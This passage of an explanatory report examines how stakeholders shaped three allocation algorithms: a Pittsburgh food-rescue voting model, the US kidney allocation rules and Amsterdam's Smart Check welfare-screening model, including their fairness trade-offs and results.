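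How stakeholders are asked for their views can also change the resulting policy. One staff member's written rule favoured recipients in poorer areas, while her learned model put more weight on travel time because the paired questions had reminded her of her daily work. She liked that the rule pushed her beyond operational thinking, but she chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. As one of three staff members, she controlled about 15 per cent of the final vote, so her choice between the rule and the learned model affected every recommendation.

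### Counting the votes

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The algorithm then combines the rankings by the Borda rule, a voting method that gives points for each position on a list. With *m* options, the option in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points from each voter. Suppose two models rank three recipients:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
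| Shelter | 1st (2 points) | 3rd (0 points) | 2 |
| Pantry | 2nd (1 point) | 1st (2 points) | 3 |
| After-school club | 3rd (0 points) | 2nd (1 point) | 1 |

The pantry wins because Model 1 ranks it second, while Model 2 puts the shelter last. Borda also suits votes predicted by a computer because it can tolerate some wrong predictions. Procaccia describes a theorem that if two options have clearly different Borda scores under people's true rankings, errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse their order.

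Participants did not want every vote to count equally. All but one thought that a group's weight should depend on its role. On average they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Thirteen of 15 put the staff highest because they ran the service and knew all of it, and 14 put donors last or joint last, including the donors themselves. Each group's votes were then shared equally among its members, with these results for the 23 models in the final algorithm:

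| Group | Models | Group's share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 | Group's share if all models counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 | 13% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 | 26% |

One staff member therefore had as much influence as five recipient organisations or eight donors. If Model 1 in the example belonged to a staff member and Model 2 to a donor, the shelter would win with about 31 points, compared with 19 for the pantry and 2 for the club.

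The participants had a good reason for the weights, but the weights gave nearly half the vote to the charity's staff, whose lopsided distribution of donations was part of the reason the charity wanted an algorithm. The staff may have judged better in a quiet session than with many donations waiting. Still, their models put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than on other factors, while the other groups weighted everything except size about equally.

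Participants saw each group's average model, and some changed their minds after comparing them. A staff member who had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives found that many did not, and wondered whether she had been listening only to those who complained. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food, but she still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it.

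Support for the Borda rule itself was weak. Some participants called it democratic or liked that it gave every organisation a score, but three had trouble thinking of any alternative. The choice of rule made little difference for this group. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared Borda with four other ways of combining 19 of the participants' models, each with an equal vote. It tested whether each person agreed with the collective ranking on at least a proportional share of pairs of recipients, which for one voter in 19 is about 5 per cent. Under all five rules, even the person who agreed least with the ranking agreed on roughly 11 times that share.

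The 11/19 figure is about 58 per cent. A random ranking would agree with anyone on half of all pairs on average, so the result for the person whose views fitted worst was only slightly better than chance. Voting rules matter more when people disagree more, so a more divided charity would need to choose its rule more carefully. Baharav and colleagues repeated the test with only the two factors that divided participants most. Under Borda, the worst-served person then agreed with the ranking on about 9 per cent of pairs, compared with 30 per cent under a version of Borda designed to be proportional.

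Strategic voting is another possible problem. Lee and colleagues think it very unlikely, because each model takes part in many unpredictable decisions and nobody can foresee how a false answer would benefit them. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, point out that using Borda instead of averaging does not necessarily prevent it. A large food pantry could manipulate the vote simply by favouring the larger organisation in every question, and its model would then rank large pantries higher for every donation. One pantry with 3 votes in 100 would gain little from this, but several acting together could gain more. There is no sign that any participant tried it.

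### Whose views the models held

The charity recruited donors, volunteers and recipients by emailing its contact list. The researchers took replies in the order they arrived, checked that the respondents had varied experience, and stopped at five to eight per group. Selecting by order of reply may have favoured the same organisations that dispatchers did, since a pantry with nobody free to answer the phone is also unlikely to answer an email quickly.

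Twenty-three participants began, counting a couple who took part together as one, and 15 finished. The other eight left because their schedules or jobs changed. All three staff members finished, as did five of the six volunteers and five of the eight recipient organisations, but only two of the six donors. The final algorithm still used the models of all eight who left. These models had correctly predicted about 82 per cent of the answers held back for testing, so they matched people's initial answers fairly well. But none of the eight reached the session in which participants inspected their models and chose one, which was meant to guard against relying on initial answers that people would later reject.

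All the participants were white except one, who was Asian. Of the 16 who gave further details, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues explain that the group resembled Pittsburgh's volunteers and charity staff, and that a study relying on people to come forward tends to reproduce such patterns. They planned to recruit more minority participants in later work.

The clients who eat the food are the people the algorithm affects most, but they had no models. They are indirect stakeholders, like the newcomers to Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues give three reasons for leaving them out. Clients usually do not know how the food reaches them, so they lack the experience to judge effects on drivers and donors. Staff at the recipient organisations know their clients and could speak for them. For privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for clients.

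The first reason is weak because most of the questions were about need, and someone who relies on a food pantry knows a good deal about poverty and how hard it is to get fresh food. Donors could vote even though, as participants noted, they have no part in the process once they have given the food away.

The second reason is better, but staff mainly know their own organisation's clients and are less able to speak for people whose pantry seldom receives anything. Staff also have their own interests, such as having deliveries arrive when someone is there to unload them. People who use food pantries had no vote, although one of the eight recipient models came from a worker at an animal shelter.

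The 2017 study had already found a way around the problem of contact details. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo interviewed five clients, four of them African American, for about 15 minutes each while they waited their turn at a pantry. Getting the same people to attend four or five sessions over a year would have been much harder, even at the $10 an hour that participants received. But the paired questions took only an hour, and a shorter set at the pantry would have produced a rough model for each client, at least as complete as the models of the eight people who dropped out.

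### The test on past donations

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that 169 donors made between March and August 2018, and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices. For each donation, they first removed recipients that were closed or could not take that type of food.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
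| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' neighbourhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income there | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations much more evenly without making drives longer. It also sent more donations to areas with higher poverty and lower incomes, though these differences were modest but statistically clear.

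Although the project was about the conflict between equity and distance, both improved because the dispatchers had been choosing familiar organisations, which were neither especially close nor especially poor. A trade-off would appear only between well-designed algorithms, such as one that cuts the median trip to four miles and one that sends twice as much food to the poorest areas. The test did not compare such alternatives.

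For the same reason, the test cannot show that participation improved the results. The only other comparison was a lottery among eligible recipients, which spread donations still more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. Almost any formula that favoured organisations that had gone a long time without food would have spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers did. To find out what the stakeholders' models added, the researchers would have needed to test them against a simple formula written by staff or engineers.

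The simulation also favoured the algorithm, because it assumed that recipients accepted the food and volunteers made the trip, while the dispatchers' record reflected unanswered calls and refusals. The Gini index counts donations per organisation, not per person fed. One recipient organisation in the study served 20 people a month and another served 500, but giving both the same number of carloads would count as perfectly equal.

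### What the charity adopted

The researchers designed a screen for dispatchers that listed the top 12 recipients, how each group's models had ranked them, and which factors stood out. The dispatcher would make the final choice, and almost all participants welcomed this. As of 2019, the voting algorithm had not yet been tried in daily use. Apparently it never was, and when Procaccia lectured on the project in 2026, the results still came from historical data. Later accounts can obscure this. *The Right to AI* (2025), for example, describes the project as having reallocated donations to organisations in poorer communities, which happened only in the simulation.

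The charity, 412 Food Rescue, did adopt a simpler tool. In 2024, Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that it and other food charities use, introduced a feature called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the feature to research with Min Kyung Lee, who led WeBuildAI. The software removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are nearby or have not had a donation for a while, but the dispatcher still makes the decision. The description does not mention stakeholder models or voting.

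Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors the staff's models favoured. The early research had identified neighbourhood figures on food insecurity as useful, but the tool does not use them because not all the regions the platform serves measure food insecurity consistently. All the participants had wanted to favour poorer areas, so the tool leaves out something they agreed on. Its makers may also have preferred a single formula because every new charity on the platform would otherwise need to recruit its own stakeholders and build their models. The project therefore had some influence on the design of the charity's software, but mostly through the list of factors, which came from interviews, rather than through the models and votes.

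Early results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Within months of the launch, Food Rescue Hero reported that organisations which had received little were getting more. Ridge later wrote in *People Over Algorithms* that deliveries to sites in the lowest quarter had doubled since the launch. There was no comparison group, and deliveries to sites selected for an unusually low count tend to rise anyway. Some of the sites may also have been new, and the total amount of food may have grown.

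A randomised trial would be a stronger test, and 412 Food Rescue has already run one on a different algorithm, which chooses the volunteers to notify about each delivery. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports that this algorithm significantly increased the rate at which volunteers claimed deliveries. The charity could test the matching methods similarly, by randomly giving dispatchers either the current list or one that stakeholders' models had voted on, and then comparing where the food went and how far volunteers drove.

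## Kidney allocation in the United States: rules made in public

When someone in the United States dies and leaves a usable kidney, software ranks the waiting patients, and their hospitals receive offers in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the system under federal law, writes the ranking rules. In July 2012 its kidney list had 92,696 people, while only about 11,000 a year received a kidney from a deceased donor. The OPTN published draft rules, heard objections in public and left the decision to a committee and a board, unlike the food charity, where stakeholders' models voted on each donation.

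David Robinson's *Voices in the code* (2022) describes how the network replaced its rules between about 2004 and 2014. In a Russell Sage Foundation interview, *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he traces the habit of consulting outsiders to Seattle in the early 1960s. Dr Belding Scribner had found a way to keep patients alive for years on dialysis, which cleans the blood by machine, but he had only four machines. He asked a panel of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to choose among the medically suitable patients. The panel closed after a public outcry over its lack of clear rules and reports that it favoured male breadwinners, but the idea that doctors should not settle such moral questions alone survived.

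### A plan to maximise years of life

By the early 2000s, a patient's rank depended mostly on time spent on the list. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) describes the drawback: long-lasting kidneys often went to patients with few years to live, while younger patients outlived their kidneys and needed another. The committee's first solution was to rank patients by an objective it named life years from transplant (LYFT):

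LYFT = expected survival with a transplant − expected survival on dialysis

OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) gives the example of a 55-year-old with diabetes who could expect to live 4.0 years on dialysis or 7.6 years after a transplant, a gain of 3.6 years. The full formula also counted each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life on dialysis.

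In February 2007 the committee presented this plan at a public forum in Dallas. Under the plan, LYFT would largely determine who received all but the riskier kidneys. About 200 people attended and another 150 joined by phone or online (Transplant Headquarters, *Kidney Allocation and Age*, 2007). The network estimated that recipients would live 11,457 more years in total. Mark Stegall, the surgeon who led the study group, told reporters that this number made it hard to argue against trying the plan (Sun Journal, 2007).

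Many objections concerned age. Jack Fassnacht, a 51-year-old lawyer who had received two transplants, supported making the most of scarce kidneys but disliked the suggestion that a life was worth more at 30 than at 50. "That just doesn't seem fair to me," he said in UPI's *Kidney recipients could be picked by age* (2007). More accurate predictions would not resolve his objection. Eidelson's *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (2013) explains that people can accept age as a good predictor of survival and still feel that a public rule based on it denies older people equal worth.

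Ranking by expected survival also disadvantages people with a disability or chronic illness that shortens life. Robinson adds that kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of high blood pressure, diabetes and poor access to care. A rule that maximised life-years could therefore penalise people for having lacked medical care.

Patients who had spent years on dialysis also complained that, under LYFT, waiting longer would not move them up the list. The committee heard that people with low scores might lose hope and that some might stop dialysis.

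### From LYFT to the rule of 2014

In 2008 the committee proposed a score that combined LYFT with time on dialysis:

score = 0.8 × (1 − *D*) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × *D*) × years on dialysis + matching points

*D* runs from 0 for the best kidneys to 1 for the worst, so LYFT mattered most for the best kidneys and not at all for the worst. The matching points, up to four, went to patients whose immune systems would reject many donors' kidneys.

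This version failed too. LYFT used 17 variables, and a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals did not know which patients to keep medically ready for surgery. The committee then considered giving most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials warned that this could violate the Age Discrimination Act, which covers federally funded programmes, and the committee dropped the proposal in 2011.

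The final rule relies on two simpler scores. One ranks kidneys by ten facts about the donor. The other, estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS), ranks adult patients by age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. The 20% of adults with the longest expected survival get preference for the best 20% of kidneys. Otherwise, patients gain points mostly by waiting, at one point per year, and time on dialysis before joining the list now counts. Children, past organ donors and people who are very hard to match get extra priority.

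Federal health officials accepted age as one part of EPTS because it stood in for conditions missing from the network's records, such as heart disease. Given two recipients, EPTS correctly predicts which will live longer about 69 per cent of the time. Adding every other available factor would raise this only to about 71 per cent.

To see how the rules differ, suppose two patients match a kidney equally well and neither has special priority. One is 30, has no diabetes and has spent one year on dialysis. The other is the network's 55-year-old with diabetes, who has spent seven years on dialysis. Assume a transplant would add nine years to the younger patient's life and 3.6 years to the older patient's.

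| Rule | 30-year-old | 55-year-old | Who gets the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 plan, most kidneys | 9 | 3.6 | 30-year-old |
| 2008 score, excellent kidney (*D* = 0.1) | 6.8 | 4.6 | 30-year-old |
| 2008 score, average kidney (*D* = 0.5) | 4.2 | 5.6 | 55-year-old |
| 2014 rule, best fifth of kidneys | In the top fifth by EPTS | Outside it | 30-year-old |
| 2014 rule, average kidney | 1 point | 7 points | 55-year-old |

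In the EPTS formula, lower scores mean longer expected survival. The younger patient scores 0.047 × (30 − 25) + 0.315 × ln(1 + 1), or about 0.45. The older patient's score, which includes extra terms for diabetes, is about 2.67. A 50-year-old without diabetes, dialysis or a previous transplant scores about 1.3, just low enough to be in the top fifth for expected survival.

### Simulations as a public argument

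The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a separate organisation that analyses the network's data, ran more than 50 simulations of possible rules. Its simulation of the old rule closely matched what had happened in 2010, which gave people some reason to trust the rest. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013), a set of slides for the board, compares the main versions:

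| Version | Life-years gained annually | Share of transplants to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

People over 50 made up 63 per cent of the waiting list. To keep more kidneys available to them, the committee settled for about a quarter of the largest possible gain, and called this a fair compromise. Anyone who disagreed could point to another row in the table and say what they would give up for it, whereas the food charity's participants had no such table.

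But the figure of 8,380 extra life-years overstates the gain. The network multiplied the number of recipients by their median survival after transplant, which includes years they would have lived anyway on dialysis. The calculation was 11,531 × 11.82 years under the old rule and 11,365 × 12.73 under the new one. The 2012 proposal also reports the median gain over staying on the waiting list, which rises only from 5.01 to 5.27 years. Using that measure, the same multiplication gives about 2,100 extra life-years, a quarter of the larger figure. The committee published both measures but put the larger one in its summary.

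### What consultation changed

The network held hearings in 2005, forums in 2007 and 2009, and rounds of written comment in 2008, 2011 and 2012. It also published plain-language explanations and videos. Some of this input can be linked to changes in the rule:

| Input | Documented effect |
|---|---|
| Dallas forum, 2007 | The committee added time on dialysis and replaced two broad classes of kidney with a continuous quality score |
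| Comments and St Louis forum, 2008–2009 | The committee gave up LYFT for something simpler |
| Legal advice and comments, 2011 | The committee dropped age matching |
| Written comments, 2012 | The committee made several technical changes |

The network's documents support a narrower claim than Robinson's account, in which the network rejected maximising benefit as unfair once it held public meetings. Objections about fairness led the committee to add dialysis time, but it gave complexity as the main reason for abandoning LYFT. Much of the complaint about complexity came from transplant hospitals. Surgeons also had doubts. *Moving kidney allocation forward*, by Freeman, Matas and colleagues, found no clear agreement on the role that LYFT should play. Legal advice, more than public comment, seems to have ended age matching.

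The last round drew 225 responses, 121 in favour and 96 against. OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) records that 43 of the opponents feared older patients would lose access. The committee made no change for them, replying that the rule had no age cutoff and that a healthy 50-year-old could qualify for the best kidneys. This was true, but the formula in effect set an age limit that the rule did not state. The committee's later slides show that 97 per cent of candidates aged 18 to 25 were in the top fifth by EPTS, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody over 55.

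Most of the changes the committee did make came from within the network. It required special consent only for the lowest-quality kidneys, as one region had suggested. It let hospitals set their own blood-test limits for some transplants across blood types, and the children's committee won a small extra priority for hard-to-match children. Patients, living donors and donors' relatives also have seats in the network's governance, but their effect on the rule is hard to trace because the minutes often don't name the members who made each argument.

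Organised groups were more likely to get a hearing, but they did not always get what they wanted. The Polycystic Kidney Disease Foundation represents people with an inherited illness that usually causes kidney failure in their fifties, often without other serious conditions. Twenty-nine opponents raised concerns about these patients' access to transplants, and the committee analysed the likely effect on them before refusing to adjust the formula. People who never reached the waiting list were much less likely to get such a hearing. Robinson points out that hospitals can lose their programmes if too many transplants fail. A surgeon told him, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." This pressure discourages hospitals from listing patients who lack transport or help at home.

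The process was also slow. The board asked for a review in 2003, approved the new rule in June 2013 and put it into effect in December 2014. By the network's larger measure, patients lost 8,380 life-years for each year of delay. But consultation can't simply be blamed for the whole loss, because a faster committee might well have adopted LYFT, which would have saved more life-years and given far fewer kidneys to older patients.

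A fairer criticism is that the network held back simpler reforms until it had settled the disputed ones. Since 2001 it had let some areas give certain type A kidneys to patients with type B blood, many of whom belonged to minorities. In 2004 it approved a trial of counting time on dialysis before registration as waiting time. Neither reform became national policy until the 2014 package.

### Results after 2014

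The whole country adopted the new rule on the same day, so researchers can compare results before and after but have no group that stayed under the old rule. Longevity matching appears to have worked as intended. *Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation* (2024) found that candidates in the top fifth by EPTS received transplants sooner and got better kidneys.

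Deaths on the waiting list fell among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, according to *Waiting-List and early posttransplant prognosis among ethnoracial groups*. The rise in deaths had already slowed after 2010, so the new rule may have caused only part of the decline. In the same data, the number of white and Black recipients who died or whose new kidney never worked began to rise again.

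*Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* suggests that middle-aged recipients may have accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra deaths after transplant. Some worsening of outcomes was foreseeable because, for the sake of fairness, the rule gave priority to people who had spent years on dialysis or were hard to match, and these patients face higher risks.

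It is too early to check the forecast of life-years. The network expected the median recipient to live 12.7 years after a transplant, and the first patients under the new rule will not reach that point until 2027.

### The race adjustment that consultation missed

Adults could start building up waiting time before dialysis if they joined the list with a glomerular filtration rate (GFR) of 20 or less. GFR is the amount of blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute. Laboratories usually estimate it from a blood test, and for years the common formulas gave a higher result for Black patients, in one version by about 16 per cent. A patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 got about 21 if the laboratory recorded them as Black, which was too high to start building up waiting time before dialysis.

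In 2008 the committee excluded patients' race from LYFT because hospitals might not record it consistently. But race affected the ranking through GFR, which looked like an objective medical measurement.

The committee debated this threshold in January 2013, after one region asked it to credit patients from the date their GFR first fell to 20. It refused the request, partly because there was no central database of GFR results. Its list of the main themes in the 225 comments does not include the race adjustment.

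The failure occurred despite concern about race. The network's Minority Affairs Committee strongly supported the credit for earlier dialysis, and the kidney committee rejected a cap on that credit because it would disproportionately harm minority patients. But the consultation was about how to use patients' medical data, and the adjustment was in a laboratory formula that the network had not written. The simulations could not reveal the problem either, because they used recorded waiting times. To find it, someone would have had to ask how each input was measured and whether the method differed by group.

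Pressure for change came largely from kidney medicine. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race. In 2022 the network proposed requiring race-neutral estimates, which the American Society of Transplantation supported, and adopted the requirement the same year. In 2023 it also required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formulas had delayed. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports on a study that linked the correction to higher transplant rates among Black patients.

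The kidney-quality score contained another race term, which raised the estimated risk of failure by about 20 per cent if the donor was Black. The 2012 proposal printed the coefficient in a table, and the network did not remove it until 2024. Publishing a formula lets people challenge it, but someone still has to notice the problem and have the standing to press for a change.

### The move to a single score, and its pause

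The 2014 rule has sharp boundaries. For example, a patient just inside the top fifth by EPTS gets preference for the best kidneys over an almost identical patient just outside it. In December 2018 the board approved a different approach for all organs, called continuous distribution. Each patient would receive a single score, a weighted sum of factors such as expected survival, waiting time and distance from the donor. The score resembles those in the food charity's learned models, except that the network sets the weights. Lungs moved to this system first, in March 2023, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (2024).

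The weights are value choices. In early 2022 the network invited patients, relatives and professionals to compare pairs of goals for kidney allocation and say how much more one goal mattered than the other. The committee considered the answers when choosing the weights but was not bound by them. Researchers have separately built models to predict people's judgments about kidney patients, but the network does not use these models to rank patients.

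Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, argue that policymakers' analytical tools have advanced little since computer simulation was introduced in 1995. This lack of progress matters more with continuous distribution, because a small change to any weight can alter the whole ranking, and a committee using ordinary simulation can examine only a few combinations of weights.

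The kidney version has been on hold since OPTN paused it in July 2025, while the kidney committee was also working on faster ways to place kidneys that hospitals tend to refuse (OPTN, 2025). The network usually consults the public before changing a rule, but early in 2026 it put a change to the lung rule into effect by emergency action and opened public comment only in May (OPTN, 2026).

The seats reserved for patients and donors can still affect whether the board can act. In March 2026 the board lost so many of these members that it fell below the legal minimum and could not hold formal votes, according to OPTN (2026). It planned a special meeting in April to restore its powers.

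A published ranking protects patients only if organisations follow it. In January 2026, an OPTN working group was drafting ways to deal with organs that go to patients out of sequence (OPTN, 2026). By June, a board member was asking for public figures on these cases for each type of organ, and staff were still preparing them.

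## Amsterdam's welfare-application model: advice to stop that did not bind

In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates advised Amsterdam not to use an algorithm at all, whereas Wikipedia's organisers, the food charity's participants and the people who commented on the kidney rules mostly argued about how one should work. The city had begun designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) in 2019 to pick out the benefit applications that its staff should investigate. Instead of stopping as the council advised, the city adjusted the model and tried it on real applicants in 2023. It dropped the model after the trial.

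The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, which studied them with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their main account, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), includes interviews with officials who worked on the model and with people who opposed it.

### What the model predicted

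When someone in Amsterdam applies for benefits, a caseworker reads the application and can pass anything suspicious to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. The applicant may wait longer for money they badly need. An investigation can end in a rejection, a lower benefit or just a corrected form. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said that more than half of investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing and that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

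The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find a real problem more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to protect people from debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Recipients who are overpaid must return the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

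Officials also knew such a project could go badly. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was meant to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a category that is broader than fraud and includes serious mistakes. The team trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that included whether the person had applied for benefits before, their total assets and how many addresses the city had on file for them. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, also mentions income and housing situation. The team left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

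The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Staff could see, for example, that someone's assets had raised their score and their housing situation had lowered it. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. One employee there would check whether the flag made sense, a second would investigate, and a third, in another department, would decide on the benefit.

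The choice of training data was risky because the people the city had investigated were not typical applicants, and the city admitted that its staff had used some subjective judgement in labelling their cases. Sennay Ghebreab, director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, whose group the city consulted, warned that a model built on such records would inherit old biases. If staff had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more than others, the model could reproduce that pattern.

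### The council's advice

Gemeente Amsterdam's ordinance, *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), set up a Participation Council of at most 15 members. It reserved at least a third of the seats for welfare clients speaking for themselves and the rest for organisations that represented clients, with one seat each. The city's executive (the mayor and aldermen) appointed the members. They could comment on any policy affecting clients, and the city had to inform them in good time. The executive had to weigh their advice expressly, but the ordinance did not require it to follow the advice or give reasons for rejecting it.

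Applicants were indirect stakeholders in Smart Check, since caseworkers and investigators would use its output. The council gave them better representation than Wikipedia's newcomers or the food charity's clients had. Its members seem to have understood the proposal. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, in late 2021 the team showed them the model's purpose, data and variables, an analysis of bias, and the effect on how staff worked. Two more meetings followed.

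The council was not persuaded and wrote in March 2022 that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Anke van der Vliet, a member in her seventies who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, told the reporters that everyone on the council had been against the model. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" she said.

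Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and that members feared another scandal. But the council had given specific reasons, and the city acted on some of them:

| The council's objection | What the city did afterwards | What remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Treating age and some other variables as signs of risk is discriminatory | Removed age and other contested variables, and tested the model for bias | Whether the remaining variables would still lead to unequal errors |
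| Processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications is disproportionate | Used fewer variables and took more care to show responsible use of data | Whether the benefits justified scoring every applicant |
| The city uses algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control | Published a register entry and gave journalists the code | Whether elected politicians wanted the model at all |

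The objection about proportion rested on a figure of about 3 per cent for fraudulent applications. This figure is plausible, because caseworkers flagged around 7 per cent of the people they screened, and if more than half of the investigations found nothing, fewer than 3.5 per cent of people had a confirmed problem. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application and that a good model would reduce the number of investigations. This is a serious reply, but it depends on the model working, and it does not answer someone who thinks the city should not score people in this way even with a model that works.

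### Correcting a system and refusing it

Critics can seek to correct a system, which means accepting its purpose and changing how it works, or refuse it because they object to the purpose or to using an algorithm for it. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, not every harm has a technical fix, particularly when critics object to the system existing at all. People can refuse collectively, by demanding that a system be withdrawn, or individually, as when Amazon drivers put stickers over the cameras the company had installed to watch them.

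A rough test is whether the objection would still apply if the system met every technical target. The team could resolve the complaint about age by deleting the variable, but the complaint about democratic control would remain, because even a perfectly fair model could go into use without a vote. The complaint about proportion would partly remain. A model that never flagged anyone wrongly would be much easier to justify, but it would still profile all applicants to find a few.

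Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also wanted to reject the system. He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He thought the city had used every tool that responsible AI experts recommend and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

The research and development team could act only on the corrections, for example by dropping a variable or rebalancing the data. Whether Amsterdam should profile welfare applicants was for the executive and the elected city council to decide, and the executive did not put the question to the council in time. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, and felt that councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

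### How one model can look biased against either group

The team had promised to test the model for bias, so it had to decide what bias meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | Flagged applicants, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
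| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. A flag was therefore more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch, and by that measure the model was biased against Dutch people. By the other three measures it was biased against non-Dutch people, and all four calculations are correct.

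Two equations connect the measures. For any group, let *s* be the flagged share, *d* the false discovery rate, *w* the false positive share and *f* the false positive rate. Let *p* be the proportion of applications that really merit investigation. Then

*w* = *s* × *d*

*w* = (1 − *p*) × *f*

The second equation gives *p* as about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants in these data. Because of this difference, some of the measures cannot be equal at the same time. If *p* differs between two groups and the model wrongly flags at least some people, then:

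- The false positive share and the false positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups.
- The flagged share, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate cannot all be equal. Any two of them can be.
- The flagged share, the false discovery rate and the false positive share can all be equal, but the false positive rate must then differ.

Suppose a model flags 200 in every 1,000 people in each group and is wrong about 50 of them. The groups are equal on the first three measures. But about 530 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating, so the model wrongly flags 9 per cent of these Dutch applicants and 12 per cent of these non-Dutch applicants. The conflict disappears if *p* is the same in both groups or if the model flags nobody wrongly.

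A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, although it cannot close all of them while it still makes mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another therefore does not follow from the equations.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. Lighthouse Reports attributes the choice to the city and does not mention any involvement by the Participation Council.

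The city's reasoning was sensible, but its measure counts everyone in a group, including people whose applications did need investigating. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch level of 13.70 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant. Van der Vliet's question about advantage and disadvantage is closer to the false positive rate, which measures how likely an honest applicant is to face an investigation. Council members could have discussed the choice between these measures without training in statistics.

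All these figures also depend on the city's labels. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, that explains some of the difference between 47 and 60 per cent, and some of the flags counted as correct were wrong.

### The reweighted model

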